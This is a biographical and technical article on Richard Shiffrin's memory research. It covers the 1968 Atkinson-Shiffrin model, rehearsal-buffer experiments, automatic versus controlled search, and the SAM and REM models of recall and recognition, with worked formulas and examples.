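# Richard Shiffrin: from the 1968 memory model to commentary on AI models

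## Yale, Stanford and the 1968 model of memory

Richard Shiffrin (born 1942) is an American cognitive scientist at Indiana University who works on human memory and attention. In his own summary, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Richard Martin Shiffrin*, he tries to understand cognition by building and testing quantitative models of whatever produces the data. The best known of these models dates from 1968, and introductory psychology courses still teach a version of it. Readers of AI research are more likely to know him from a 2023 commentary, written with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, on testing language models with the methods of cognitive psychology. (A language model is an AI system trained on text to predict what comes next, such as GPT-3.)

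### Training

Shiffrin was in Yale's class of 1964 and took his doctorate in 1968 in Stanford's programme in mathematical psychology, according to Yale University's *Richard Shiffrin '64 wins Rumelhart Prize*. Mathematical psychologists state theories as equations or simulations and test them against data. The Yale page mistakenly places him at George Mason University, which was only the venue for his prize lecture. His adviser at Stanford was Richard Atkinson, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Richard Martin Shiffrin* lists his thesis as *Search and Retrieval Processes in Long-term Memory*. He also worked with Gordon Bower, another Stanford psychologist. In *A Student of Memory* (Griffiths, 2026), a 21-minute episode of the oral history *The Cognition Project*, Shiffrin describes Stanford in the 1960s from a student's perspective.

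Stanford was a good place to learn modelling. In 1961 Bower had studied a standard laboratory task in which people learn pairs of items and use the first to recall the second. His model had just two states, learned and not learned. It was a Markov chain, meaning that the next step depends only on the present state. Though simple, it matched the number of errors people made, the trial of their last error and the length of their runs of errors. In 1964 Atkinson and a colleague, Edward Crothers, proposed a model with four states: not yet learned, held in short-term memory, forgotten from short-term memory and held in long-term memory. Malmberg, Raaijmakers and Shiffrin (2019), in *50 years of research sparked by Atkinson and Shiffrin (1968)*, trace the 1968 model fairly directly to this work. The early models stopped at permanent storage, but Atkinson and Shiffrin wanted to explain why people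 fail to recall things they have stored. In a 1965 technical report they were already writing about rehearsal and searching memory.

### The 1968 chapter

"Human Memory: A Proposed System and Its Control Processes" appeared in volume 2 of the series *The Psychology of Learning and Motivation* and is just over a hundred pages long. Far more people know its diagram than have read it. In *Atkinson and Shiffrin's (1968) influential model overshadowed their contemporary theory*, an introduction to a reprint of the chapter, John Wixted (2023) admits that he taught the textbook version for years before reading the original.

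A trace is the record that one experience leaves in memory. A cue is the information a person uses to search memory, such as a word or the setting in which they learned it. Recall means producing a remembered item, and recognition means judging whether one has met a presented item before. Atkinson and Shiffrin gave an example of a trace that was in memory but could not be found without the right cue. They asked a graduate student for the capital of the state of Washington, and the student gave up after a long struggle. Later the student named Salem as the capital of Oregon and at once added that Washington's was Olympia, having learned the two together.

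The chapter's main distinction is between the fixed structure of memory and control processes, the strategies people choose, such as rehearsing, coding or searching. Atkinson and Shiffrin compared memory to a computer with a programmer at a remote console. Structure corresponds to the hardware and any built-in programs the programmer cannot alter, while control processes correspond to the programs the programmer writes. People choose control processes to suit the instructions, the material and their past experience, so the same memory can behave quite differently in two tasks that look alike.

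The first of the structure's three parts is a sensory register, which holds a lot of incoming information and loses it almost immediately. The best evidence for it came from George Sperling's experiments on vision. People who saw an array of letters for an instant could usually write down about six. But if a signal right after the display told them which row to report, they reported that row accurately. They could not have known which row to expect, so the whole array must still have been available to them. A few hundred milliseconds later it was gone. Atkinson and Shiffrin did not know whether hearing or touch had anything comparable.

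Part of this information goes on to the short-term store, which holds it for seconds unless the person rehearses it. A 1959 experiment by Peterson and Peterson gave a rough estimate of this duration. People heard three consonants and then counted backwards by threes, which stopped them from rehearsing. After 3 seconds they recalled the consonants almost perfectly, and after 15 to 18 seconds they were right about 8% of the time. Atkinson and Shiffrin attributed the remaining 8% to the long-term store, the large and lasting part of the system, where a weak trace had formed before the counting began. This is consistent with another experimenter's finding that recall levelled off at a higher rate when people repeated the consonants more before counting. Because both stores contribute to performance in experiments with brief delays, Atkinson and Shiffrin refused to equate the short-term store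 with "short-term memory", the usual name for such experiments.

"Transfer" between stores means copying, so information that reaches the long-term store also stays in the short-term store until it decays there. Information also moves from the long-term store to the short-term store. A person who reads the word "cow" has to find its sound in the long-term store before the sound can enter the short-term store, and the associated word "milk" may enter with it.

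Many psychologists in 1968 did not believe that memory had separate short-term and long-term stores. To argue that it did, Atkinson and Shiffrin relied most on Brenda Milner's patients, who had lost tissue around the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. These patients could repeat a string of digits normally and keep words in mind for minutes by rehearsing, yet they seemed unable to add anything new to the long-term store. Atkinson and Shiffrin acknowledged that there were only a few such patients, that their brains had been abnormal before surgery, and that the severity of the deficit varied. They then turned to patients with damage on only one side, whose doctors had used an injection to briefly disable one or the other side of the brain. Memory failed in almost all cases when the injection disabled the undamaged side, but not when it disabled the damaged side. This evidence seems stronger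 because it includes a proper comparison.

### The rehearsal buffer

Most of the modelling concerned one control process, rehearsal. Suppose an item fades from the short-term store in 1.1 seconds and each rehearsal takes a quarter of a second. Someone who cycles through five items in a fixed order spends one second on the other four before returning to each item, just before it fades. A sixth item would make this gap too long. Rehearsing in random order would also eventually leave some item unrehearsed for too long.

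Atkinson and Shiffrin called such a scheme a rehearsal buffer and compared it to a bin that always contains exactly *n* items. Each new item displaces an old one. While an item stays in the bin, information about it accumulates in the long-term store. After it leaves, its short-term trace fades quickly, leaving only the long-term trace for recall.

The rehearsal buffer is a strategy, not a fixed part of the memory system. People set one up when rote repetition helps, and shrink or abandon it when another method works better, such as inventing an image that links two words. A fixed-size buffer should therefore appear only in some tasks, and to test the idea, Atkinson and Shiffrin had to design a task that encouraged one.

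### Numbers and letters

They designed a task that made long-term learning close to useless. Nine Stanford students each came for at least twelve daily sessions. At the start of a session, a computer paired each of 4, 6 or 8 two-digit numbers with a random letter. The student then completed 220 trials of eleven seconds each. In each trial, one of the numbers appeared alone, and the student typed the letter last paired with it, guessing if necessary and getting no feedback. The same number then appeared with a new letter to learn in place of the old one.

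Suppose 31 appears with Q, the next trial uses a different number, and then 31 appears alone. The answer is Q, and the lag, the number of trials in between, is one. The student then sees 31 with S. A strong memory of 31 with Q is now only harmful, so students relied on rehearsal.

The model for this task has four parameters. The buffer holds $r$ pairs. If the number on the screen is already in the buffer, its new letter simply replaces the old one. If it is not, the new pair enters with probability $\alpha$ and knocks out one of the others at random. Each trial in the buffer adds an amount $\theta$ of information to the long-term store. After the pair has left, each further trial multiplies that information by $\tau$, a number below one. A pair that spent $j$ trials in the buffer and comes up at lag $i$ thus has $j\theta\tau^{i-j}$ left, and the chance of getting it right from the long-term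 store is

$$\rho_{ij} = 1-(1-g)\,e^{-j\theta\tau^{i-j}}$$

where $g$ is 1/26, the chance of guessing the letter. With no information left the formula gives 1/26, and with a great deal it approaches 1. Students always get a pair right if it is still in the buffer, and also if the test comes at lag zero. For longer lags, write $\beta_k$ for the probability that a pair stays in the buffer for exactly $k$ trials. The chance of a correct answer at lag $i$ is then

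$$\Pr(C_i) = \Big[1-\sum_{k=0}^{i}\beta_k\Big] + \sum_{k=0}^{i}\beta_k\,\rho_{ik}$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the pair is still in the buffer. The last sum covers pairs that have dropped out or never got in.

Atkinson and Shiffrin fitted all three conditions with one set of parameter values: $r = 2$, $\alpha = .39$, $\theta = .40$ and $\tau = .93$. With these values, a pair that spent two trials in the buffer has about a 49% chance of being retrieved from the long-term store at lag 5, and about 27% at lag 17. Averaged over lags, the model gave success rates of .562, .469 and .426 for 4, 6 and 8 numbers, while the students scored .548, .472 and .421. The model differed between conditions only in how many numbers were in play. With more numbers, the one on the screen is less often in the buffer already, so new pairs push old ones out more often.

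Atkinson and Shiffrin gave two reasons why the buffer held only two pairs, although most people can repeat five to eight digits without error. They said that two pairs contain four digits and two letters, and that the constant tests left less time for rehearsal.

A model with four adjustable parameters can fit many curves, so a close fit is only moderately impressive. Atkinson and Shiffrin ran a better test using the same parameter values, without refitting. They picked out the cases where every trial between study and test had used a single number. Once that number is in the buffer, it replaces only itself, so the other pairs stay there. The model therefore predicted slower forgetting, and forgetting slowed by very nearly the predicted amount. However, when students made mistakes, they gave the letter previously paired with the number about 7% of the time, compared with 4% expected by chance.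 Old memory traces evidently interfered slightly, which the model had left out for simplicity.

The second experiment led Atkinson and Shiffrin to drop the rule that a new pair automatically replaces one just tested. Students still had 4, 6 or 8 pairs to keep in mind, but every new pair now came with a fresh number. The curves for the three conditions overlapped, whereas under the old rule they should have separated as before. In the revised model, each new pair entered the buffer with probability $\alpha$, displacing a pair at random, even one still needed. The students did report rehearsing pairs they no longer needed. The revised model fitted the data very well, again with a buffer of two, though the rate of transfer to the long-term store fell from .40 to .17.

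This episode can be read as the framework working as intended, with the stores staying the same while the strategy changes with the task. But a theorist who can revise the strategy after seeing the data has a lot of freedom, and the students' own reports only partly limited that freedom.

### What the textbooks left out

Wixted reread the 1968 chapter and found that it already contained much of what later research supposedly used to refute the model. In the textbook version of the model, attention moves information from sensory memory to short-term memory, and information reaches long-term memory only through rehearsal.

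Atkinson and Shiffrin offered a general framework for building models and said explicitly that it was not a finished theory. They left open whether information can pass directly from the sensory register to the long-term store. They called the short-term store the subject's "working memory", meaning the information a person is currently holding and manipulating, years before that term became the name of a rival theory. They also thought there was more than one such store. Someone who looks at a pineapple, they wrote, might retrieve its name, taste, smell and feel and send them to "various short-term stores".

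Atkinson and Shiffrin thought coding was a better way to learn than rote repetition, which they believed leaves only a weak trace on its own. Coding meant using what one already knows to change or add to what is in the short-term store. They cited an unpublished experiment by Clark and Bower in which people learned pairs of words. Those told to form an elaborate mental picture joining the two words beat the control group by more than 40% in the probability of a correct answer. In 1972 Fergus Craik and Robert Lockhart made a similar idea famous as "levels of processing", and many people took it as an objection to Atkinson and Shiffrin.

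Wixted guesses that the chapter came to be seen as a theory of rote rehearsal because its experiments concentrate on repetition. That sounds right, since the models in the second half have a single verbal store and a constant rate of transfer, which is very nearly the textbook picture. Wixted does not credit Atkinson and Shiffrin with what came later, because Craik, Alan Baddeley and their colleagues did the experiments that changed people's minds.

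### One short-term store or several?

The main challenge came in 1974 from two British psychologists, Baddeley and Graham Hitch. If people think in the short-term store, as the chapter claimed, then filling it should severely disrupt their thinking. To test this, they had people repeat strings of random digits while reasoning, understanding language or learning. Baddeley, Hitch and Allen (2018), in *From short-term store to multicomponent working memory*, recall that longer strings did make people worse at all three, but much less than Baddeley and Hitch had expected. In 1970, Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington had also described a patient who could repeat only two digits, yet had an apparently normal long-term memory and no general trouble thinking. That is very hard to reconcile with a single workspace through which everything must pass.

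Baddeley and Hitch therefore divided the store into a phonological loop for speech sounds, a visuo-spatial sketchpad for images and locations, and a central executive that directs attention. In 2000 Baddeley added a fourth part, which binds information from different sources into episodes.

In their 2019 review, Malmberg and colleagues, including Shiffrin, call the dispute "more of perspective than reality". They regard the 1974 model as one instance of the 1968 framework. The phonological loop closely resembles the verbal short-term store, and the central executive does the job of control processes. They expect the two versions to be hard to tell apart by experiment. They say the evidence for a visual store was indeterminate in 1968 and became convincing later.

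This reply succeeds on the number of stores, since the chapter plainly allows for several, but it explains the patient less well. If words reach the long-term store through the verbal short-term store, someone who can hold only two digits should learn words badly. Wixted suggests that meaningful material may need hardly any time in the short-term store because it already has strong associations in the long-term one. Baddeley and colleagues report that a similar patient, PV, retained words well but did badly with made-up ones, which fits this suggestion because made-up words have no such associations. Still, the 1968 models don't contain the mechanism Wixted suggests. The framework survives because it is broad, which also makes it hard to refute.

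Baddeley and colleagues describe their work as an extension of the 1968 model, and they defend its separate short-term store against psychologists who think short-term memory is just the active part of long-term memory. One of their arguments, taken from Dennis Norris, concerns repeated items. To remember 971312, a person has to register that 1 occurs in two places. Activating a single long-term entry for "1" cannot record both places, so something else must keep a temporary record.

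A different finding from 1974 was harder to explain with the buffer. When people recall a list in any order, they do best on the last few items. The buffer explanation is that they are still rehearsing those items. A distracting task after the list should empty the buffer and remove the advantage, and it does. But when Robert Bjork and William Whitten put distraction between the items as well, the advantage survived the delay. Malmberg and colleagues answer that a person's mental context drifts during the list, and that a search cued by the most recent context will favour the latest items. This explains the result, but it is an addition to the 1968 model. They also concede that neither the 1968 model nor its direct successors predicted that people tend to recall a list forwards, going from one item to the next more often than to the one before.

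None of this has hurt the chapter's standing. By October 2018 it had been cited over 10,000 times, according to Baddeley and colleagues. In *Reflections on the multi-store model of memory*, Hitch recalls that when he was a research student at Cambridge, the chapter mattered because it brought a decade of discoveries together in one accessible account. Shiffrin next developed the part on searching the long-term store, which was also the subject of his thesis and later grew into the SAM model.

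## Indiana University: attention and the search of memory, 1968 to 1990

Shiffrin moved to Indiana University in 1968. *Storage and Retrieval Processes in Long-Term Memory* (Shiffrin and Atkinson, 1969) came out the next year, still with a Stanford byline. It treated the long-term store as permanent and attributed forgetting to the search, which grows less efficient as new information arrives. In 1977 Shiffrin published two long papers on attention with Walter Schneider, and around 1980 he built a full model of the memory search.

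### Controlled and automatic search

The 1968 chapter had treated strategies such as rehearsal as things people choose. Shiffrin and Schneider wanted to know what happens to a strategy after thousands of practice trials.

At the start of each trial, a person saw one to four characters to look for, called the memory set. Twenty frames, each containing one to four characters, then flashed by in immediate succession. Half the trials contained one target, a character from the memory set. All the other characters were distractors. The experimenters varied how long each frame lasted to measure how much time people needed to find the target.

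The relationship between targets and distractors across trials mattered most. In consistent mapping, a target was never a distractor, so a person might always look for digits among consonants. In varied mapping, targets and distractors came from the same category and swapped roles from trial to trial, so a person might look for M on one trial and ignore it on the next.

Under varied mapping, people did much worse as the load (the size of the memory set multiplied by the number of characters in each frame) increased. Under consistent mapping, the load made almost no difference, and even the hardest condition was easier than the easiest varied one. In *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) propose that varied mapping forces people into a controlled search, in which they compare one member of the memory set with every character in the frame, then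 switch to the next member, and stop when they find a match. With four characters in memory and two in the frame, this can take eight comparisons. Consistent practice lets people use automatic detection instead, in which the target draws their attention and they no longer have to check the characters one at a time. This is an example of automatic processing, which takes little effort or attention after long consistent practice.

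People probably did different kinds of search in the two conditions, rather than the same search at different speeds. The evidence comes from an experiment with two targets in some trials. Under varied mapping, people did worst when the second target came in the next frame, and they did better when the two targets were identical. Under consistent mapping, they did worst when the targets appeared together, and better when they were different. Speeding up a single process should not reverse these patterns.

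A more serious problem with the first paper's experiments was that the consistent condition pitted digits against letters. People may have been fast because they already knew the two categories, not because of the consistency. Shiffrin and Schneider therefore trained four new people using only consonants. Two looked for letters from B to L among letters from Q to Z, and the other two did the opposite. The memory set always had four letters, and each frame had two.

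Over the first 1,500 trials, with frames of 200 milliseconds, people went from detecting just over 50% of the targets to about 90%. At first they said they were rehearsing the memory set hard, but after about 600 trials they only glanced at it. The experimenters then shortened the frames to 120 milliseconds for another 600 trials, and by the end people detected about 82% of the targets. Shiffrin and Schneider estimated that a controlled search would have needed frames of 600 to 800 milliseconds to do as well.

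Then they swapped the targets and distractors, told the participants about the change and went back to 200-millisecond frames. Detection fell well below its level on the first day, before any practice. Reaching 90% took about 2,100 trials after the swap, compared with about 900 originally.

A second reversal experiment used digits and letters, with people who had already done roughly 20,000 trials and were detecting both of two targets about 80% of the time. When the experimenters swapped the targets and distractors, this rate fell to about 20%, and it barely improved over the next 12 blocks of 132 trials. Everyone had predicted that the swap would make no difference. Digits and letters were just as distinct after the swap, so familiar categories can't be what makes detection automatic. Changing the characters in the varied condition hardly affected performance.

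Categories do help in another way. In a third experiment, people learned two fixed groups of four letters, but either group could provide the targets on a given trial. After enough practice, they did as well when looking for four letters as when looking for two. Shiffrin and Schneider think people had begun to search for the group as a whole, which takes fewer comparisons but is still a controlled search.

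Going back to a controlled search should only have returned people to their starting level, so it does not explain why they dropped below it. Shiffrin and Schneider argue that the old targets, now distractors, kept pulling attention away. They found support for this in a fourth experiment, where people often missed a real target if a former target appeared at the same moment in a position they were supposed to ignore. Their explanation seems the most natural reading of the reversal data, although these experiments had very few participants, each doing a great many trials.

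### How SAM searches memory

In 1978 Shiffrin and Jeroen Raaijmakers, a psychologist at the University of Nijmegen in the Netherlands, began work on SAM (Search of Associative Memory). According to Malmberg and colleagues, they first meant only to extend the 1968 account of searching the long-term store. SAM's main innovation was to spell out how cues direct the search.

Raaijmakers and Shiffrin (1981), in *Search of Associative Memory*, kept the rehearsal buffer, this time with room for four words. The longer a word stays in the buffer, the more strongly its trace becomes tied to the context, meaning the setting and the person's state of mind. Two words that share the buffer also become tied to each other. At test, each cue therefore has some strength of association with each trace. With a single cue, write $S_i$ for its strength to trace $i$. The search first samples one trace and then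 tries to recover enough from it to name the word:

$$P_{\text{sample}}(i)=\frac{S_i}{\sum_j S_j} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{recover}}(i)=1-e^{-S_i}$$

In an invented example, three traces have strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the single cue has a weight of 1, so the strengths enter the formulas unchanged. The strengths add up to 1, so the search samples the first trace with probability 0.6. It then recovers the word with probability $1-e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.45. The chance of recalling the first word on one attempt is therefore about 0.27. For the other two words it is about 0.08 and 0.01, so the attempt recalls no word about 64% of the time.

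Sampling depends on a trace's relative strength, and recovery depends on its absolute strength. Suppose the list had a fourth word with a strength of 1. The first trace would be as strong as before and as easy to recover once sampled, but the search would sample it only 30% of the time, halving the chance of recall. In SAM, people forget in this way, without losing anything from the long-term store.

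When the search uses two cues, their strengths to each trace are multiplied to determine how likely it is to sample that trace. Suppose the context has the three strengths above, and a word cue has strengths of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the same traces. The products are 0.06, 0.24 and 0.01, so the search now samples the second trace about 77% of the time. The chance of recovering the word from that trace depends on the sum of its two strengths, and is $1-e^{-1.1}$, or about 0.67. The chance of recalling the second word on one attempt therefore rises from 0.08 to about 0.52.

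In the model, a person recalling a list starts with the context as the only cue. Each newly recalled word joins the context as a cue, until another word replaces it or it fails three times in a row. If the search samples a trace but fails to recover it, sampling it again with the same cues also fails, but a new cue may recover it. Successful recall strengthens the trace's ties to the cues, which makes the search more likely to return to words it has already found. The main search ends after 30 failures in total, and the model then searches once more for new words, using the recalled words as cues.

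Raaijmakers and Shiffrin fitted this model to an experiment with lists of 10 to 40 words, each word shown for half a second to eight seconds. The model matched the average number of words recalled in all 20 conditions quite well. But it had ten parameters, and Raaijmakers and Shiffrin themselves said that this fit gave it no serious support.

They put more weight on a puzzle that Norman Slamecka had reported in 1968. If people study a list and then get some of its words as hints, they recall the remaining words no better than people without hints, and often slightly worse. With lists of 30 common words, for example, Slamecka's control group recalled 7.04 of the remaining words, and the group with hints recalled 6.79. Slamecka concluded that people don't use associations between words when they recall a list, because if they did, the hints should have helped.

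SAM relies heavily on such associations and still predicts the result. People without hints also have word cues, because they use the words they have just recalled. Words that were in the buffer together form overlapping clusters, and in simulations the control group's own cues tended to lead to clusters that contained more of the remaining words. This outweighed the extra chances of recovery that the hints provided. The prediction held under nearly every change Raaijmakers and Shiffrin made to the assumptions and parameters.

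SAM wrongly predicted that when a list has several categories, hints from the wrong category would harm recall. In experiments they do no harm. Although the model had many parameters, no combination of their values removed the error while keeping the correct predictions. Raaijmakers and Shiffrin suggested that people ignore such hints, which is plausible but was untested.

### Recognition as a sum

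SAM began as a model of recall, and in 1984 Gary Gillund and Shiffrin extended it to recognition. In a 2007 lecture included in the Association for Psychological Science's *Models of Memory*, Shiffrin described recall as a search for particular traces and recognition as a judgment of "a general feeling of familiarity".

Gillund and Shiffrin treated familiarity as the denominator of the sampling formula, the sum over all traces. The cues are the context and the test word. In the example above, the second word's products add up to 0.31. A word that was never on the list has only weak ties to the traces, say 0.1 to each, and its products add up to 0.10. A person who answers "old" whenever the sum exceeds 0.2 would judge both words correctly. In practice the strengths vary, so the sums for old and new words overlap and people make mistakes.

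Gillund and Shiffrin allowed that people might search their memory during recognition as well, but found no data that required this assumption. Malmberg and colleagues explain this partly by Gillund and Shiffrin's focus on accuracy. Atkinson's group had looked at speed, and proposed that people answer quickly when a word feels very familiar or very unfamiliar, and search their memory only when its familiarity is in between.

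Other psychologists built models on the same principle in the 1980s. They became known as global matching models because each compares the test item with everything in memory. Criss and Koop (2015) credit them with explaining data from many kinds of memory task.

### The list-strength effect and differentiation

Researchers already agreed that longer lists are harder to remember, which is called the list-length effect. In 1990 Shiffrin, Roger Ratcliff and Steven Clark published two papers on the list-strength effect, which is what happens to memory when a list stays the same length but people study some of its words more. Wikipedia mistakenly calls this the list-length effect.

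A sum over all traces should be less reliable for telling studied words from new ones in both cases. If extra study doubles the strength between the context and the first trace, from 0.6 to 1.2, the sum for the second word rises from 0.31 to 0.37, and the sum for the new word rises from 0.10 to 0.16. The gap stays at 0.21, but the first trace's larger contribution also varies more, so the two words are harder to tell apart.

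To test this, the experimenters compared lists of strong words, lists of weak words and mixed lists with half of each. As Caplan and Guitard (2025) explain in *Inverted list-strength effects in recognition*, a strong word in a mixed list of 30 competes with 14 other strong words and 15 weak ones, while in an all-strong list it competes with 29 strong ones. Strong words should therefore do better in mixed lists than in all-strong lists, and weak words should do worse in mixed lists than in all-weak lists.

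The psychologists Endel Tulving and Reid Hastie showed in 1972 that this does happen in free recall. In recognition, Ratcliff, Clark and Shiffrin found almost no effect on average, and the effect was reversed when they compared one second of study with two. Almost every global matching model, including Shiffrin's own, had made the wrong prediction.

In the second paper, Shiffrin, Ratcliff and Clark proposed to repair the theory with differentiation, the idea that a trace becomes less similar to other items as it is learned better. A sketchy trace of "table" might match "cable" fairly well, while a fuller one contains more details that don't fit. Kilic, Criss and colleagues (2017) add that differentiation requires repeated experiences of an item to accumulate in a single trace, because if every repetition left a separate trace, more study would have the same effect as a longer list.

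In the example, suppose that extra study doubles the first trace's strength to the context but halves its match to other words, from 0.1 to 0.05. Its contribution to their sums is then 1.2 times 0.05, or 0.06, the same as before, so recognition doesn't suffer. Free recall still suffers because it often relies on the context alone. The first trace now accounts for 1.2 of a total of 1.6, and the second trace's chance of being sampled falls from 0.30 to about 0.19.

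The experiments could have hidden a real effect if, with a mixed list, people borrowed some of a strong word's study time to keep rehearsing the weak word before it, which would even out the difference. Ratcliff and his colleagues limited this by grouping words of the same strength together. Yonelinas and colleagues (1992) did find a list-strength effect in recognition and suspected the opposite kind of borrowing, with people taking time from weak words to rehearse strong ones. Their checks for it were inconclusive. A year earlier, Kevin Murnane and Shiffrin had looked for borrowing in either direction and found no sign of it.

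The repair has a weakness. It explains a missing effect by two opposite effects that happen to cancel, so it could explain almost any outcome by changing the balance between them. It does fit the later results better than one main rival, in which the words on a list barely interfere with each other. Caplan and Guitard found the reversed effect in all six of their experimental groups when they varied study time, and that rival has no obvious way to produce it. But they also found that people recognised weak words less often in all-weak lists than in mixed ones, which the standard version of differentiation does not predict.

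In 1990, differentiation was an extra assumption that Shiffrin and his colleagues had added to save the theory. It did not follow from the model itself until REM, in 1997.

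## Memory as inference, and recognition by his field, 1990 to 2023

REM (Retrieving Effectively from Memory) grew out of Shiffrin's sabbatical at the University of Amsterdam in 1994 and 1995. He published it with a student, Mark Steyvers. In *A model for recognition memory* (1997), they admit that SAM's formulas were fairly arbitrary. Multiplying cue strengths had useful properties, but many other rules would have had them too. For REM, they asked how best to decide whether a word was on a list when memory traces are incomplete and partly wrong. That question has a definite answer, which they derived from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

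They argued that evolution has probably made memory good at finding matches, so the best possible method may be a useful guide to the one memory actually uses. They didn't insist that the brain does this arithmetic.

### What REM stores

In REM, a word is a list of 20 feature values, each a positive whole number. Low numbers stand for common values and high numbers for rare ones. Cox and Shiffrin (2026), in *Computational Models of Memory*, an article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, give the first letter of a word as an example. "Shoe" would have a low number for this feature because many words start with S, and "zebra" would have a high one. The probability that a feature has the value $v$ is

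$$P(V=v) = g(1-g)^{v-1}$$

where $g$ lies between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 0.4, then 40% of features have the value 1, 24% have the value 2, and only about 5% have the value 5.

While a person studies a word, memory makes repeated attempts to store each feature. Each attempt succeeds with a small probability, $u^*$. A stored feature is a correct copy with probability $c$. Otherwise it is a random value from the distribution above, and may be right by chance. Once stored, a value does not change, even if it is wrong.

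In the simulations, $u^*$ was 0.04 and $c$ was 0.7. Each feature of a word got ten storage attempts with longer study and seven with shorter study. On average, a trace therefore held about 6.7 or 5 of the 20 features, respectively, and three in ten of those were random values.

### How REM recognises a word

REM compares the test word with every trace from the list. For each trace, it calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed matches and mismatches if the trace came from the test word, divided by their probability if it came from a different word.

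If a stored feature doesn't match the test word but the trace came from that word, the feature must have been copied incorrectly, which happens with probability $1-c$. If the trace came from a different word, the stored value is effectively random. Each mismatch therefore multiplies the ratio by $1-c$, whatever the values are.

The value does matter for a match. A different word's trace contains the value $v$ only by chance, with probability $g(1-g)^{v-1}$. The test word's own trace can contain it through correct copying or through a lucky error. A match on a rare value is therefore stronger evidence, because it is less likely to be a coincidence. Features that memory never stored have no effect. Multiplying everything together gives the ratio for trace $j$:

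$$\lambda_j = (1-c)^{n_{jq}} \prod_{v=1}^{\infty} \left[\frac{c+(1-c)\,g(1-g)^{v-1}}{g(1-g)^{v-1}}\right]^{n_{vjm}}$$

Here $n_{jq}$ is the number of mismatches and $n_{vjm}$ is the number of matches on the value $v$. The odds that the test word is old are the average of the ratios for all $n$ traces:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lambda_j$$

The formula uses an average because, if the word is old, each of the $n$ traces is equally likely to be that word's trace. It also assumes that half the test words are old, as in most experiments. REM's response is "old" if the odds exceed 1, meaning the word is more likely old than new.

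In an invented example, a list has two words, $g$ is 0.4 and $c$ is 0.7. A match on the value 1 multiplies the ratio by 2.05, a match on the value 5 by about 13.8, and a mismatch by 0.3. Suppose the test word matches the first trace on a 1 and a 5 and mismatches it once. The ratio for that trace is 2.05 × 13.8 × 0.3, or about 8.5. The test word matches the second trace on a 1 and mismatches it twice, which gives a ratio of 2.05 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.18. The two ratios average about 4.3, so the answer is "old".

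### Rare words, long lists and strong lists

People recognise rare words better than common ones. In the example, if the match on a 5 had instead been a match on another 1, the first ratio would have been only about 1.3. The average would then have been about 0.7, so the answer would have been "new", even though the same number of features matched.

Shiffrin and Steyvers assumed that rare words have more rare features. They generated the features of rare words with a $g$ of 0.325 and those of common words with 0.45, but always used 0.4 to calculate the ratios, to represent a lifetime's experience of words. About 21% of a rare word's features have a value of 5 or more, compared with 9% for a common word. Common features also match other words' traces by chance more often, so common words that were not on the list produce more false alarms (wrong "old" answers).

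Rare words thus get more correct "old" answers and fewer false alarms, a pattern called the mirror effect. Earlier models could produce it only by assuming that people judged how common each test word was and adjusted their threshold to match. REM produces it with the threshold fixed at 1.

Shorter lists show the same pattern. When a test word is new, the ratios have a long-run average of exactly 1, but most are well below 1 and a few are very large, so the average over a short list is usually below 1. Over a longer list, the average tends to be closer to 1 and is more often above it, so people make more false alarms. When the word is old, the large ratio from its own trace counts for less in the average over a longer list, so people miss the word more often.

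Studying the other words for longer has a different effect. Suppose the second trace in the example gains one more feature, which doesn't match the test word. Its ratio drops from 0.18 to about 0.06, and the average hardly moves from 4.3. Adding a third word with a ratio of 0.18 would instead lower the average to about 3.0. This is how REM accounts for the list-strength result. A fuller trace of another word is usually easier to tell apart from the test word, so differentiation now follows from how REM stores and compares features.

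This also improves on the 1990 repair to SAM, which needed two opposite effects to cancel. In REM, context only selects which traces to compare, so nothing offsets differentiation. REM therefore makes a riskier prediction, that recognition should benefit more as the other words become stronger. In 1997 Shiffrin and Steyvers said that nobody had tested this prediction adequately.

Differentiation still requires repetitions of a word to build up in one trace, so Shiffrin and Steyvers simulated how this could happen. If a pair of words seemed old during study, the model added the new information to the best-matching earlier trace. It matched repeated pairs to their own earlier trace 92% of the time with a list length of 8, and 79% with a list length of 80. A 1991 experiment by Murnane and Shiffrin fits this mechanism, though Shiffrin already knew the result when he built the model. When words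 were repeated in new pairings, which would match the old traces less well, the repetitions did harm recognition of other words.

Shiffrin and Steyvers tried only a few sets of parameter values and didn't fit the data in detail, so they showed that REM predicts the direction of the effects but left their exact sizes untested. Predicting the direction is still a good result for a model with so few parameters and one fixed threshold. The psychologists McClelland and Chappell had independently presented a very similar model in 1994, and Shiffrin and Steyvers acknowledged that the mathematics was much the same. The main difference is that each trace in McClelland and Chappell's model has its own odds, which depend on an estimate of how many words were on the list.

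REM also leaves a lot out. Cox and Shiffrin note that it doesn't cover how quickly or confidently people answer, or the new traces people form during the test. They defend such omissions by arguing that nobody could understand a model of everything.

### Do other words interfere at all?

In REM, SAM and most rival models, people make recognition mistakes because other words on the list interfere. Dennis and Humphreys (2001) rejected this explanation in *A context noise model of episodic word recognition*. In their model, the interference comes from earlier contexts in which the person met the test word. Someone tested on "casino" might wrongly say "old" because they read the word yesterday, but never because "poker" was on the list.

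If Dennis and Humphreys were right, REM would explain a list-length effect that doesn't really exist. They suggested that longer lists only seem harder because, for example, people's attention drifts or more time passes before the test. They also suggested that people falsely recognise words that resemble those on the list because, while studying "poker", for instance, they may think of "casino" and store it as if it had been there.

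Criss and Shiffrin (2004), in *Context Noise and Item Noise Jointly Determine Recognition Memory*, replied with two experiments. In the first, 67 students rated how well faces and words went together, without knowing that a memory test would follow. The list contained two, six or nine faces of each type, such as people of similar age and hairstyle. Studying one stranger's face probably would not make someone think of another particular stranger. Yet as the number of similar faces on the list increased from two to nine, false alarms rose from about 21% to 30% for new women's faces and from 21% to 31% for new men's faces. Dennis and Humphreys had restricted their model to familiar items, so the face results cannot refute it. But false alarms to words rose too, and a single explanation for both increases seems better than two.

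The second experiment varied both kinds of interference. Another 107 students studied three lists of 92 words and then had to say "old" only to words from the third. They made more false alarms to words from the earlier lists, as both theories predict. They also made more false alarms when the third list contained more words from the test word's category, even if they had never studied the test word. This is evidence against a model with no interference from other words, although the students could still have thought of related words while studying. Criss and Shiffrin had tried to limit this by giving them rating tasks and not mentioning a test.

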